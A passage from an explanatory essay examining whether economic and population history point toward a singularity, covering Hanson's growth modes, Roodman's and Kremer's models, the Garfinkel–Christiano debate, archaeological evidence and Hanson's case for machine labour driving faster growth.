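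$$\frac{nD}{k} + \frac{nD}{k^2} + \frac{nD}{k^3} + \dots = \frac{nD}{k-1}$$

years together. With ten doublings per mode, a present doubling time of 15 years and hundredfold speed-ups, this is 150/99, or about 1.5 years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 15 years | 150 years |
| Next | 55 days | 18 months |
| Second | 13 hours | 5.5 days |
| Third | 8 minutes | 79 minutes |
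| Fourth | 5 seconds | 47 seconds |

Output rises about a thousandfold in each mode, so if infinitely many modes fit into 1.5 years, output becomes infinite by the end of that period. Roodman notes on this basis that Hanson's approach also produces a singularity if one follows it through a cascade of revolutions. In the comment on Garfinkel's essay, he adds that the revolution after next could come within days. Modeling growth as separate episodes instead of smooth acceleration is therefore not enough to avoid infinite output.

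Hanson's series of growth modes is roughly a stepped version of Roodman's smooth hyperbolic curve. In a smooth hyperbolic model, the growth rate is proportional to $y^B$, where $y$ is output. In the series of modes, growth becomes $k$ times faster after every $n$ doublings of output, which corresponds to $B = \log_2 k / n$. For ten doublings and a hundredfold speed-up, $B$ is 0.66, close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55.

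The speed-ups don't have to be large for the total time to be finite. If each mode were only twice as fast as the last, all the later modes together would take 150 years.

The simplest way to remove the end point is to assume a last mode, in which output keeps doubling at the same rate until something stops it and never becomes infinite. Hanson expects something like this and considers an infinite series of modes "quite unreasonable". He estimates that even a next mode with a two-year doubling time would last only 40 years if it ran for twenty doublings, and that growth would then reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

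Shrinking speed-ups can also remove it, if they shrink fast enough. Suppose the speed-ups are 100, 10, about 3.2 and so on, each the square root of the one before. Their product never exceeds 10,000, so the doubling time stays above 13 hours and every mode lasts at least five days. An infinite number of modes would therefore take infinite time. If the speed-ups instead fell from 100 to 2 and stayed there, the total time would still be finite.

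In principle, the series of modes could go on forever if each mode lasted for more doublings than the one before. But the number of doublings would have to grow as fast as the speed, so a mode of ten doublings would be followed by one of a thousand. A thousand doublings multiply output by a number with 302 digits, and physical limits would surely stop growth first. A minimum length for each transition is much more plausible. If reorganising production takes at least a month, infinitely many reorganisations take forever. The second mode in the table lasts less than a week, which leaves little time to build anything.

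All of this assumes that the transitions follow a regular pattern, but there are only two or three to infer it from. *A note on historical economic growth*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, finds no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess if they do. That seems about right, since two or three cases are enough to make another transition plausible but not to support an infinite series.

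### Cities that have to innovate ever faster

A model of city growth also produces a series of accelerating transitions. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues reported that measures of wealth and innovation grow with a city's population raised to a power of about 1.2, so a city with twice the population of another produces about 15% more per person. Infrastructure such as roads and cables grows with a power of about 0.8, so the larger city needs about 13% less of it per person.

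They turned this into an equation for growth, which Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, restate as

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{Y_0}{E}N^{\beta} - \frac{R}{E}N$$

where $N$ is population. The city obtains resources of $Y_0 N^{\beta}$, spends $R$ on maintaining each person, and needs $E$ to add one more. If $\beta$ is below 1, growth levels off, as it does in an animal. If $\beta$ is above 1 and the city produces more than it needs for upkeep, the surplus per person rises with size. Growth then speeds up until the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

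A real city runs short of some resource before that date, and then it stagnates or collapses unless a major innovation resets the conditions. The reset starts a new growth curve with a new date, which comes sooner because the city is now larger, so the time between innovations shrinks in proportion to $1/N^{\beta-1}$. This acceleration is gentle compared with Hanson's. At $\beta = 1.2$, a tenfold rise in population shortens the interval by 37%, and a city has to become 32 times larger to halve it.

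Wong and Bartlett, who extend the model to a whole civilisation, say that the intervals add up to a finite time only if $\beta$ is above 2. This is correct if every cycle adds the same number of people. If every cycle instead multiplies the population by the same factor, the intervals form a series like the one for growth modes, and their total is finite for any $\beta$ above 1. With $\beta = 1.2$ and tenfold growth per cycle, all later cycles together would take about 1.7 times as long as the present one.

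The equation describes what a city needs to keep growing, but gives no reason to expect that the city will get it. Based on the equation, Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilisation connected like one global city would eventually miss an innovation and collapse, unless it deliberately gave up unlimited growth. The same mathematics can therefore support a forecast of either ever faster transitions or collapse.

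A serious objection to using the equation as a law of growth is that its exponent of 1.2 comes from comparing large and small cities at a single moment, and a growing city need not follow the line that connects them. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) reports that growth did not follow this line for output, electricity use and road length in Chinese cities, or for traffic delays in American ones. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (2026) argues more generally that the exponent across cities need not match the growth exponent of any single city, even if every city follows its own well-defined rule.

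Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date also depends on the exact formula. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) considers output per person that rises with the logarithm of population instead of a power of it. Growth then still accelerates, but never reaches infinity in finite time. For cities of 100,000 to 10 million people, the two formulas can stay within about 10% of each other, so noisy data may not show which is right.

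### Milestones and the dispute between Kurzweil and Modis

Other writers, of whom the inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best known, measure acceleration by the gaps between great events. As Fisher and Severini explain in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, with rapid growth followed by a plateau. But each technology builds on the ones before it, and he argues that this produces a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last. He extends this "law of accelerating returns" back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

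Theodore Modis drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. According to Sandberg, Modis collected evolutionary turning points from various sources and estimated how much each one added to the complexity of the world. The best fit was a single large S-curve with the present about halfway up, which would mean that change is about to slow down. Kurzweil replotted the data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. In reply, Modis criticized Kurzweil's method, the independence of the data and the general assumption that technology accelerates.

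The same data can support both an exponential and an S-curve because the two look almost exactly alike early on and separate clearly only around the S-curve's midpoint, which is where Modis places us. His measure of complexity doesn't help to distinguish them. He assumed that each jump in complexity was inversely proportional to the time until the next event, so closely spaced events count as large jumps by construction. Agreement between different lists of events also adds little evidence if their compilers read the same textbooks.

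Other lists lead to other dates. Gerald Hawkins fitted an equation to five great shifts in human thought, in which each gap between shifts is a quarter of the one before. This is the finite series again with $k = 4$, so the time left after any gap is a third of that gap, and the sequence ends in 2053. Robert Aunger listed changes in how systems control energy and found that the gaps between them had shrunk over the long run, but that the transitions themselves had stopped getting shorter in the last century. He thought this ruled out a technological singularity. D. J. LePoire studied the subfields of physics and placed the midpoint of progress in physics in 1925.

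Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the most explicit mathematics. They took two lists from the literature on "big history", which covers everything from the origin of the Milky Way to the emergence of democracy. For one of them, the number of milestones per year is

$$\rho = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

where $t$ is the year. The gap between milestones is thus always about half of the time left until 2029. It was 49 years in 1929 and a little over four years in 2020, and by the end of 2026 it should be about one year. The other list gives a similar curve that ends in 2027. It is hard to say whether the world has kept to this schedule, because nobody has a rule for deciding which recent events rank with the origin of life.

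Bellina and colleagues explain the curves by assuming that new things arise from combinations of existing ones. Ten elements have about a thousand possible combinations and twenty have about a million, so even a small success rate produces explosive growth. But the infinity disappears if innovation happens in separate steps, as it does in Roodman's economy that reinvests once a generation. The continuous and stepwise versions diverge as the date approaches. Bellina and colleagues warn against using the fitted values for long-term prediction.

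They also correct a common confusion between the milestone and population data. In the population data, the number of people follows a hyperbola, whereas in the milestone data only the *rate* of new events does. The total number of milestones rises much more slowly. The similar-looking curves are therefore not evidence of a single underlying process.

The way people choose milestones could create much of the pattern. We know recent history in more detail than ancient history, and events from our own century seem more important to us than they may seem later. Suppose someone picks events from about 3,000, 300 and 30 years ago. The gaps between them are 2,700 and 270 years. If each gap continues to be a tenth of the one before, the series converges on the day the list was made. Someone who picked events this way in 1800 would have found a singularity in 1800. The end dates of 2027 and 2029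 are only a few years after Bellina and colleagues published their fits, which this bias would also produce.

The selection of events for milestone lists can't explain all the evidence for acceleration, because the figures for world population and output don't depend on anyone choosing events. But it does mean that the lists add little to the evidence from those figures.

### The missing cause

None of these trends shows what would cause the next transition. *Non-causal models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes a test for such forecasts. A forecast fails if there is a plausible alternative history in which the past trend changes but the outcome does not, or the outcome changes but the trend does not. Better crops or more animals suitable for domestication could have brought farming forward by thousands of years, which would have changed the intervals that Hanson extrapolates. It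 is hard to see why this would also change how long after the steam engine people learn to build thinking machines. Conversely, if human brains had been easy to preserve and slice, people might have been able to copy them into computers by the 1970s, with the same economic history up to then. The essay concludes that Hanson's and Kurzweil's models both fail, while Moore's law passes because nobody can easily think of a small change that would have stopped it.

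One commenter replied that the real difference was the number of cases, about 25 for Moore's law and four for Hanson. Another pointed out that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after some two million years of hunting. That looks too regular to be a coincidence and suggests that transitions depend on some common process. But an obvious candidate is the end of the last ice age, which has no counterpart in the industrial era.

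Hanson suggests that a new mode of growth might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy might make more attempts at finding one. This explains why transitions could recur and why they might come after similar amounts of growth, but not what the next innovation would be. It could be superhuman AI, machines of ordinary human ability or something nobody has thought of, and past growth curves would look the same.

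The historical record provides some evidence about whether a singularity requires a new kind of mind. One transition in Hanson's longer series, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, did involve a new kind of mind. By Hanson's figures, it sped up growth by a factor of about 150, while farming, which required no new kind of mind, sped it up by a factor of about 250. This counts against the idea that farming was too small a change to be a precedent for Vinge's singularity. The comparison is loose because it compares doublings of brain size with doublings of population and output.

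The growth trend does not show what will cause the next transition, so Hanson needs a separate economic argument for that. He thinks the cause will probably be machines that can replace human labour, because most other innovations affect too small a part of the economy. This argument could be right even if the growth modes were an illusion, and it would be no stronger if they fit two million years of data perfectly.

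## Acceleration through people and ideas, and what the historical record shows

The usual explanation for past accelerations is that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. If this loop drove past growth and were still running, it could lead to a singularity without AI. But it broke down in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow as people got richer, and researchers disagree about how much of the earlier acceleration it explains.

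### How more people could mean faster growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived accelerating growth from four assumptions:

1. Output depends on technology $A$, population $p$ and a fixed amount of land. This gives $Y = A p^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less.
2. Population grows when income per person is above some level $\bar{y}$ and shrinks when it is below. Kremer treats the adjustment as instantaneous, so income stays at $\bar{y}$.
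3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are.
4. Everyone can use an invention at the same time, and each invention improves technology by the same percentage.

Income per person is $A p^{\alpha - 1}$. Setting this equal to $\bar{y}$ gives the population that a given technology can support:

$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Kremer puts $1-\alpha$, the share of output that goes to landowners, at about a third in farming societies. Technology that is 1% better then supports about 3% more people. The last two assumptions make the growth rate of technology equal to $g p$, where $g$ is research productivity per person. Population grows $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology, so

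$$\frac{\dot{p}}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\, p$$

where $\dot{p}$ is the change in population per year. A population twice as large grows twice as fast. This is hyperbolic growth with $B = 1$.

The fourth assumption is the most doubtful, because ideas may get harder to find. Kremer therefore also uses a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones, $\dot{A} = g p^{\psi} A^{\phi}$. Here $\psi$ is above 1 if inventors stimulate one another and below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. A $\phi$ below 1 means that the same research effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances. Population growth is then proportional to

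$$p^{\,\psi - (1-\alpha)(1-\phi)}$$

Suppose that $\psi$ is 1 and $\phi$ is 0, so each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. The exponent is still about two thirds, and growth still accelerates towards infinity. Diminishing returns to research matter surprisingly little here because small improvements in technology support large increases in population.

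Kremer argues that ideas spread, so the population that matters for a country's technology is everyone whose ideas can eventually reach it. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use technology that other countries invented. This is his answer to the objection that China and India had enormous populations but produced few inventions in recent centuries. He also allows for the possibility that poor people invent less. Crowding lowers income, but with land's share of output at a third, a larger population would slow technology down only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

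### Kremer's two tests

Kremer used estimates of world population over the past million years, divided into 37 periods. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the line through the data passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model predicts. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600.

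His other test is a natural experiment that began around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island. If population drives invention, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have developed technology faster.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's model |
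|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | no figure |

The regions' technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, whereas Australia had only hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If population made no difference, the chance of the five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

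This is evidence for the loop, and it doesn't depend on guesses about how many people lived in 5000 BC. But five regions is a small sample, and they differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. The sizes fit less well than the order. For the Americas, the model predicts about a sixth of the population in Kremer's figures. It also matches the Old World only if growth responds about six times as strongly to population as it did in his test on world data.

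### A curve that ended in November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had reached the same kind of curve by a different argument. Most animals compete with one another for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and form coalitions, which von Foerster and his colleagues compared to a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition plays better, so growth should rise with numbers. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted

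$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $t$ is the year. The typical error was about 7%, and the uncertainty in the final date was five and a half years either way. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300. Their great-great-grandchildren would not starve, they concluded, but would be "squeezed to death".

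The date has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive, whereas the formula gives more than 200 billion for the beginning of 2026. This failure took a long time to show in the population totals. Willms observes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, even though its growth rate had peaked in 1968. This seems to be because population was already above the curve in 1960, by about 8% on Kremer's figure, and slower growth took decades to close that gap. In the 1980s population grew by 1.8% a year, when the curve required about 2.4%.

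A close fit also doesn't show that the true curve ever reaches infinity. The 2021 paper *Footprints to singularity* fits population from 1700 to 1987 to within 10%, using a formula in which the growth rate grows exponentially but population never becomes infinite.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

A plague or an invention changes what comes after it, but Kremer and von Foerster treat history as a smooth curve with errors scattered around it. David Roodman built these lasting effects into his model of world output by adding a random shock at every moment, using the mathematics that financial economists use to price options. His account for Open Philanthropy describes simulating the last 12,000 years thousands of times.

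In a sample of twenty simulations, one economy explodes by 3000 BC and others have not done so by AD 5000. The median explosion date is 1527 for simulations starting in 10,000 BC, and 2047, give or take 16 years, for those starting from actual output in 2019. Randomness therefore changes the timing a great deal but hardly affects whether an explosion happens. In the model, the chance of never having one after 2019 is 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. That figure is not credible as a real-world probability, and Roodman doesn't believe it, because it assumes the equation stays true.

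His estimate of $B$, about 0.55, is well below Kremer's 1. In Jones's equation with $\psi = 1$, it would imply a $\phi$ of about −0.35, so each invention would add less to technology than the one before, even in absolute terms. Growth would still accelerate. (This translation is rough, because it assumes that income stays at subsistence, which stopped being true in the nineteenth century.)

Roodman ran the same test for other dates, each time fitting the model only to earlier data. If the model is right, actual output should be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the simulated range. Output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, as it had been in 1820, and all four results since 1990 were low. Industrial growth was more sudden than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

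His output figures also depend on the population figures. For 10,000 BC, he multiplied 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Until about 1800, changes in world output mostly reflect changes in population, so errors in the population figures carry over to the output figures.

### Why richer people broke the loop

Kremer explained the slowdown in population growth with a fuller version of his model, in which population takes time to respond to better technology. For most of history, technology improved slowly enough for population to keep up. As technology sped up, population fell behind and income per person began to rise. At low incomes, extra money helps more children survive. Above some level of income, further gains reduce population growth because parents have fewer children.

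Economists have several explanations for this. When wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, particularly if women's wages rise relative to men's. Education raises the cost of each child and gives parents a reason to have fewer. Parents may also stop relying on children for support in old age. Whatever the mix of causes, more ideas still raise output, but the loop breaks because higher output no longer leads to a larger population.

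Kremer's estimate from world data implies that a population of about 8 billion should grow by roughly 4% a year, but in 2020 the actual rate was about 1%.

The loop would have hit a limit even if nobody had wanted smaller families. If every woman had eight children who survived to adulthood, population would grow by about 5% a year. With Kremer's estimates of $\phi$ and $\psi$ for the modern period (0.4 and 1.2), this means technology would eventually improve by about 10% a year. That would be a major acceleration, but far slower than the doubling every few weeks in Hanson's forecast.

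### What population forecasts imply for a singularity without AI

The United Nations' 2024 projections have world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly declining. *Footprints to singularity* predicted in 2021 that the peak would come within ten years, which now looks much too early. Neither forecast has population growth returning to near its 1960s rate.

In Jones's equation, when population grows at a constant rate $n$, technology eventually grows at $\psi n/(1-\phi)$, which is $2n$ with Kremer's numbers. Zero population growth therefore leads to a long slowdown in technology growth if nothing replaces the missing births. The table starts from 2% growth in technology and holds population constant.

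| | First doubling of technology | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant population | 43 years | 65 years | 99 years |

Each doubling takes about 1.5 times as long as the one before, which is the reverse of a singularity. If the population instead shrank by 1% a year indefinitely, technology would never become more than about 3.2 times as good as it is today. These figures depend on Kremer's rough estimates. If $\phi$ were exactly 1, a constant population could sustain steady growth, but that growth would not accelerate.

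More researchers per head might make up the difference for a time. Ideas come from people who have the time and training to look for them, and only about one person in a thousand works in research. In principle, the number of researchers could rise a hundredfold without any population growth. If it grew by 10% a year, that rise would take 48 years, and with Kremer's numbers, technology would improve by 20% a year during that period.

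This is probably far too optimistic. In Kremer's numbers, all modern technological growth comes from population growth of 1% a year, but the number of researchers in rich countries has grown much faster since the middle of the twentieth century. If it grew at 4% a year while technology grew at 2%, 20% growth in technology would require 40% more researchers every year. A hundredfold increase in researchers would sustain this for only 14 years. The new researchers would also presumably be less suited to the work, on average, than those who had already chosen it.

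A larger educated population helps in a similar way. Many people who might have become inventors grow up in places without good schools or laboratories, so spreading education could raise the world's research effort for decades. Nobody has shown why it should do more than that, and universal schooling can be achieved only once. It could slow or postpone the decline in growth, and perhaps speed growth up temporarily, but it doesn't restore a loop in which each increase causes the next.

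More money alone doesn't restore the loop either. Roodman points out that the world has never had more to spend on research, and in his model this is enough to keep growth accelerating even as ideas get harder to find. But much of the cost of research is salaries. If output and wages double while the population stays the same, twice the research budget employs the same number of people. More spending would buy proportionally more research only if something other than people, such as machines, could do the work.

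### Did growth really accelerate before industry?

The argument so far treats the ancient figures as accurate. Ben Garfinkel checked them in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it.

His main complaint is about the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they hadn't pulled numbers out of the sky, "Well, not often." Figures for earlier periods are no better. Hanson (2000) notes that Edward Deevey's estimates for 25,000 BC and before never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and cite no sources. De Long, in a paper posted by Equitable Growth, warns that agreement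 between authorities doesn't make their estimates correct. Several analyses also reuse the same numbers, so agreement between them is little extra evidence. For example, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses De Long's series to find that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy.

Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that random errors in the population estimates should hide a link between population and growth rather than create one, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. He also thought that if McEvedy and Jones had any theory in mind, it was one of sudden jumps followed by plateaus, which would bias their figures against his theory. Both points are fair, but they do little to support his result if the figures contain almost no information.

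Garfinkel then assumed, for the sake of argument, that the figures were accurate. He fitted growth as a power of population, which is Roodman's equation with $B$ as the exponent, to the data up to 1700 and got an interval for $B$ of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Adding later data, he found that $B$ was not clearly above zero until about 1750. When he gave longer periods more weight, $B$ was above zero most of the time, but mainly because of a single data point, for growth between 10,000 BC and 5000 BC.

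Including the industrial era makes $B$ clearly positive, as Kremer found, but this doesn't show that growth had been accelerating all along. Garfinkel gives the example of a world with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. The same method would find a positive $B$ there too, although the growth rate changed only once.

### The replies from Christiano and Roodman

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of the criticism of the data in his reply to Garfinkel. He thought an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 would be enough to remove the apparent acceleration after that date. Kremer's figures bear this out:

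| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to 1 | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million (1.5 times as many) | 0.042% | 0.034% |

With the higher figure, growth slows. Since nobody knows the population of the ancient world to within a factor of 1.5, these two periods are weak evidence about whether growth accelerated.

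Christiano did not think this favoured Garfinkel's alternative, though. A series of exponential phases has many adjustable numbers, so any particular version should start with a lower probability. It also poorly fits the period after 1500, the only one with fairly reliable data, when growth accelerated more or less continuously. Christiano thinks acceleration happens somewhat randomly, on a timescale set by the current doubling time. He thinks history gives a reason to take the possibility of another acceleration seriously, but does not show that it must come soon.

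Garfinkel answered that a change from farming to industry could take centuries and need not look like two clean exponentials. The period after 1500 was also unusual because maize and potatoes from the Americas let people in Europe and China farm land that had been of little use. Population therefore rose for reasons that had little to do with its previous size. He doubted that even the figures for 1500 to 1800 were good enough to show the exact shape of the curve.

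Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had tested whether $B = 1$, as Kremer's theory in its simplest form requires, when what matters for a singularity is whether $B$ is above zero. Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important question. His interval of −0.2 to 0.5 rules out 1, but it includes 0, which means no acceleration, and values only slightly below Roodman's 0.55. Even if the data from before 1700 are accurate, they therefore can't distinguish steady growth from a trend towards infinity.

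Roodman also thought it quite possible that any bursts of acceleration are all in the past.

### Reasons to believe in a single step

Garfinkel leans towards the view that there has been one big change since the beginning of farming, around the Industrial Revolution. He treats the beginning of farming as a separate, earlier change. Most of his reasons come from economic history rather than the population figures.

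The most serious objection is geographical. If invention depended mainly on population, China should have industrialised before Britain. China was about as advanced and had roughly 30 times as many people, yet historians usually describe its technological progress in this period as negligible. Kremer's point about ideas spreading explains why small countries can become rich, but not why so many of the inventions came from one small country.

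Garfinkel also thinks institutions and energy matter too much to leave out. North and South Korea had similar histories until the middle of the twentieth century, but since then the South's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as the North's for long periods. If a barrier that large held back every country before 1800 but only some afterwards, the result could be a single jump in worldwide growth. Energy was one such barrier. Before coal, nearly all of it came from plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals. The economic historian Robert Allen argues in detail that Britain got past this barrier because trade had raised wages and coal was cheap, which made it profitable to build machines that used coal to save labour.

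Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something made them all change together, because changes at different times would add up to a fairly smooth total. He also gave little weight to the gap between Britain and China. The timing of takeoff in Roodman's model varies randomly by around 500 years, so a delay of a few centuries in one region would not be surprising.

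Both replies seem right, but the second implies that the theory explains little of what historians want to know about the Industrial Revolution, because the theory is compatible with takeoff in Britain in 1800 or China in 2300. It may still describe the long-run trend correctly.

Two accelerations are still clear. Nobody disputes that growth has been far faster over the last 300 years than over the previous 10,000. And growth before farming must have been extremely slow on average. Even if the estimate for 10,000 BC is wrong by a factor of ten, the average growth rate over the preceding 190,000 years changes by only about 0.001 percentage points a year, because the error is spread over so many years. The main uncertainty is how growth changed between these periods.

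### What archaeology adds

Archaeologists have since tried to measure ancient population more directly, by counting radiocarbon dates. If a region has twice as many dated hearths and bones from one century as from another, it probably had more people in the century with more remains. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024) uses a global database of such dates to reconstruct population in eight regions.

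Each region had a major upward shift, but at very different times:

| Region | Approximate date of the shift (years ago) |
|---|---|
| Middle East | 10,400 |
| Europe | 6,400 |
| East Asia | 5,700 |
| South America | 4,500 |
| West Africa | 3,900 |
| North America | 2,700 |
| South Africa | 2,600 |
| Australia | 2,300 |

Growth within these expansions came in five to ten waves per region. Lima and colleagues report that growth rates rose with population during the transitions, as they did during the Industrial Revolution. Their model also includes competition, which eventually slows growth.

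This supports part of Kremer's theory. Larger populations do seem to have grown faster for a while, including in Australia, where people were still hunting and gathering. But the bursts stalled after some centuries, unlike a feedback loop that speeds up growth for 10,000 years. Many regional bursts at different dates could still add up to a fairly smooth curve for the whole world.

Other recent work reaches similar conclusions. *A model of long-term population growth* reports that three decades of research show long periods of roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, interrupted by declines and by centuries or even millennia with no clear trend. *Global population* tracks world population from the end of the last ice age to 2023 and finds that growth did not rise steadily but changed pattern several times, for example around the fall of the Roman Empire.

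Radiocarbon data have problems of their own. Old material decays, archaeologists dig more in some places than others, and irregularities in the curve that converts measurements into calendar dates can look like booms and busts. Lima and colleagues excluded nine of their seventeen regions, mainly because of suspected bias, and smoothed the rest over 200 years. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* raises another doubt in its title, since growth rates estimated from archaeological dates disagree with those demographers observe in living groups. Garfinkel himself gave a one-in-three chance that such data are useless for choosing between steady acceleration and jumps. He had also looked at genetic estimates, but a commenter pointed out that these measure "effective" population size, which can fall while the actual population rises.

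Several jumps of uneven size seem somewhat more likely than either a smooth curve or a single step, but the evidence is weak. Which pattern is correct matters more for some versions of the singularity than for others.

### Which history each kind of singularity needs

A forecast that simply extends the curve, like Roodman's date of 2047, depends on steady acceleration and on the slowdown since the 1960s being temporary. Higher incomes no longer lead to more births, which is a specific reason to doubt that the slowdown is temporary. Even a perfect hyperbola up to 1960 would therefore not be enough to support the forecast.

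Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode depends on several past jumps, preferably in a regular pattern. Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps alone would justify putting the chance of at least one more above 50%. They would be much weaker evidence of when it would come or how large it would be.

If growth has jumped only once since farming began, there is hardly any pattern to extrapolate. Predicting a future singularity would then require a separate argument about what would cause it, just as someone in 1700 would have needed to know about coal and steam engines to predict the Industrial Revolution.

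A singularity driven by machines that do human work requires that more workers and researchers lead to faster progress, which is the part of Kremer's theory that the isolated regions support best. It doesn't require the historical growth curve to have a particular shape. Steady acceleration would be further evidence that more people speed up progress, while a single step caused by institutions or energy would weaken the case, because something other than the number of inventors would have been holding growth back. The intelligence explosion depends even less on the historical record, since its central claim is about how well machines can improve themselves.

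A singularity produced by people alone needs both a history of acceleration and a way for the number of researchers to keep growing as output grows. Births kept that number growing with output for thousands of years, at least in Kremer's account, but they no longer do.

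## The view that human-level machine labour is enough

If factories could make machines that do people's jobs, higher output would lead to a larger workforce, as it did when better harvests kept more children alive. Robin Hanson thinks this could start a new growth mode even if the machines were no cleverer than the people they replaced.

### Hanson's argument by elimination

In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson looks for an innovation that could speed up the whole economy. He first rules out innovations in farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction, because each sector makes up a small percentage of economic activity in rich countries. If one of them accounts for 5% of output and its products become free, the people and machines it used can do something else, and total output rises once, by about 5%. Hanson applies the same reasoning to radical nanotechnology (machines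 that build things atom by atom). He thinks it would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which he puts at under 10% of American output.

Labour is a much larger part of the economy. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and Hanson thinks much of the rest pays for labour indirectly, because company profits largely reflect entrepreneurs' past work. A substitute for human workers would therefore affect nearly every product at once.

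This is a good reason to look at labour first, but it doesn't rule out other possibilities. A sector's share of output shows how much the economy would gain if only that sector changed. Cotton and coal were small parts of the British economy in 1750, so the same reasoning would have ruled them out. Hanson also allows for an innovation that could "dramatically improve" human labour instead of replacing it, which could include human enhancement.

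Machines have been taking over human jobs for centuries without causing an explosion. To explain this, Hanson compares tasks to a landscape in which the ones people do best are on high ground, and machines to a rising sea. So far the sea has covered a few tasks at a time, and cheap machine work has made the remaining human tasks more valuable. But if a great many jobs lie on a plateau at about the same height, a small further rise would flood them all. Growth would then speed up for three reasons:

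- Factories could make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. Hanson thinks this could easily double or quadruple the growth rate.
- The price of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so workers made of computers would keep getting cheaper at that rate.
- Technology improves faster when more people use and study it, so a boom in machine workers would also speed up progress in computers.

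Hanson writes that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as humans seem "sufficient to produce very rapid growth". But quadrupling the growth rate only cuts the economy's doubling time from 15 years to just under four. His forecast that the economy will double every week to every month therefore depends mostly on computers continuing to get cheaper and better.

An earlier formal model by Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, depends on this even more. Once machines do human jobs, the growth rate in the model is

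$$g = \frac{a + mc}{1 - k - m}$$

where $a$ is the growth of general technology (1% a year) and $c$ is the rate at which computers get cheaper (35% a year, which halves their price every two years). The other two numbers measure how much output responds to each kind of capital: $k$ is 0.5 for ordinary capital, and $m$ is 0.27 for computers, including machine workers. Growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If computer prices stopped falling, $c$ would be zero and growth would be 4.3%, the same as before the machines arrived.

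Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs taken together, so doubling every worker, machine and building less than doubles output. He made this assumption because economists usually look for steady growth, and without diminishing returns, growth in his model would keep accelerating. Under that assumption, human-level machines are enough only if they keep getting cheaper.

### Copies of human brains

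Whole brain emulation is the clearest case of labour that someone could copy without improving it. Researchers would scan a particular human brain in enough detail to map its cells and connections, then build a computer model in which each simulated cell responds to inputs as the original does. If this worked, the emulation would have the scanned person's abilities, though it might think faster. Hanson guesses that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Firms could train a few emulations intensively and copy the best ones.

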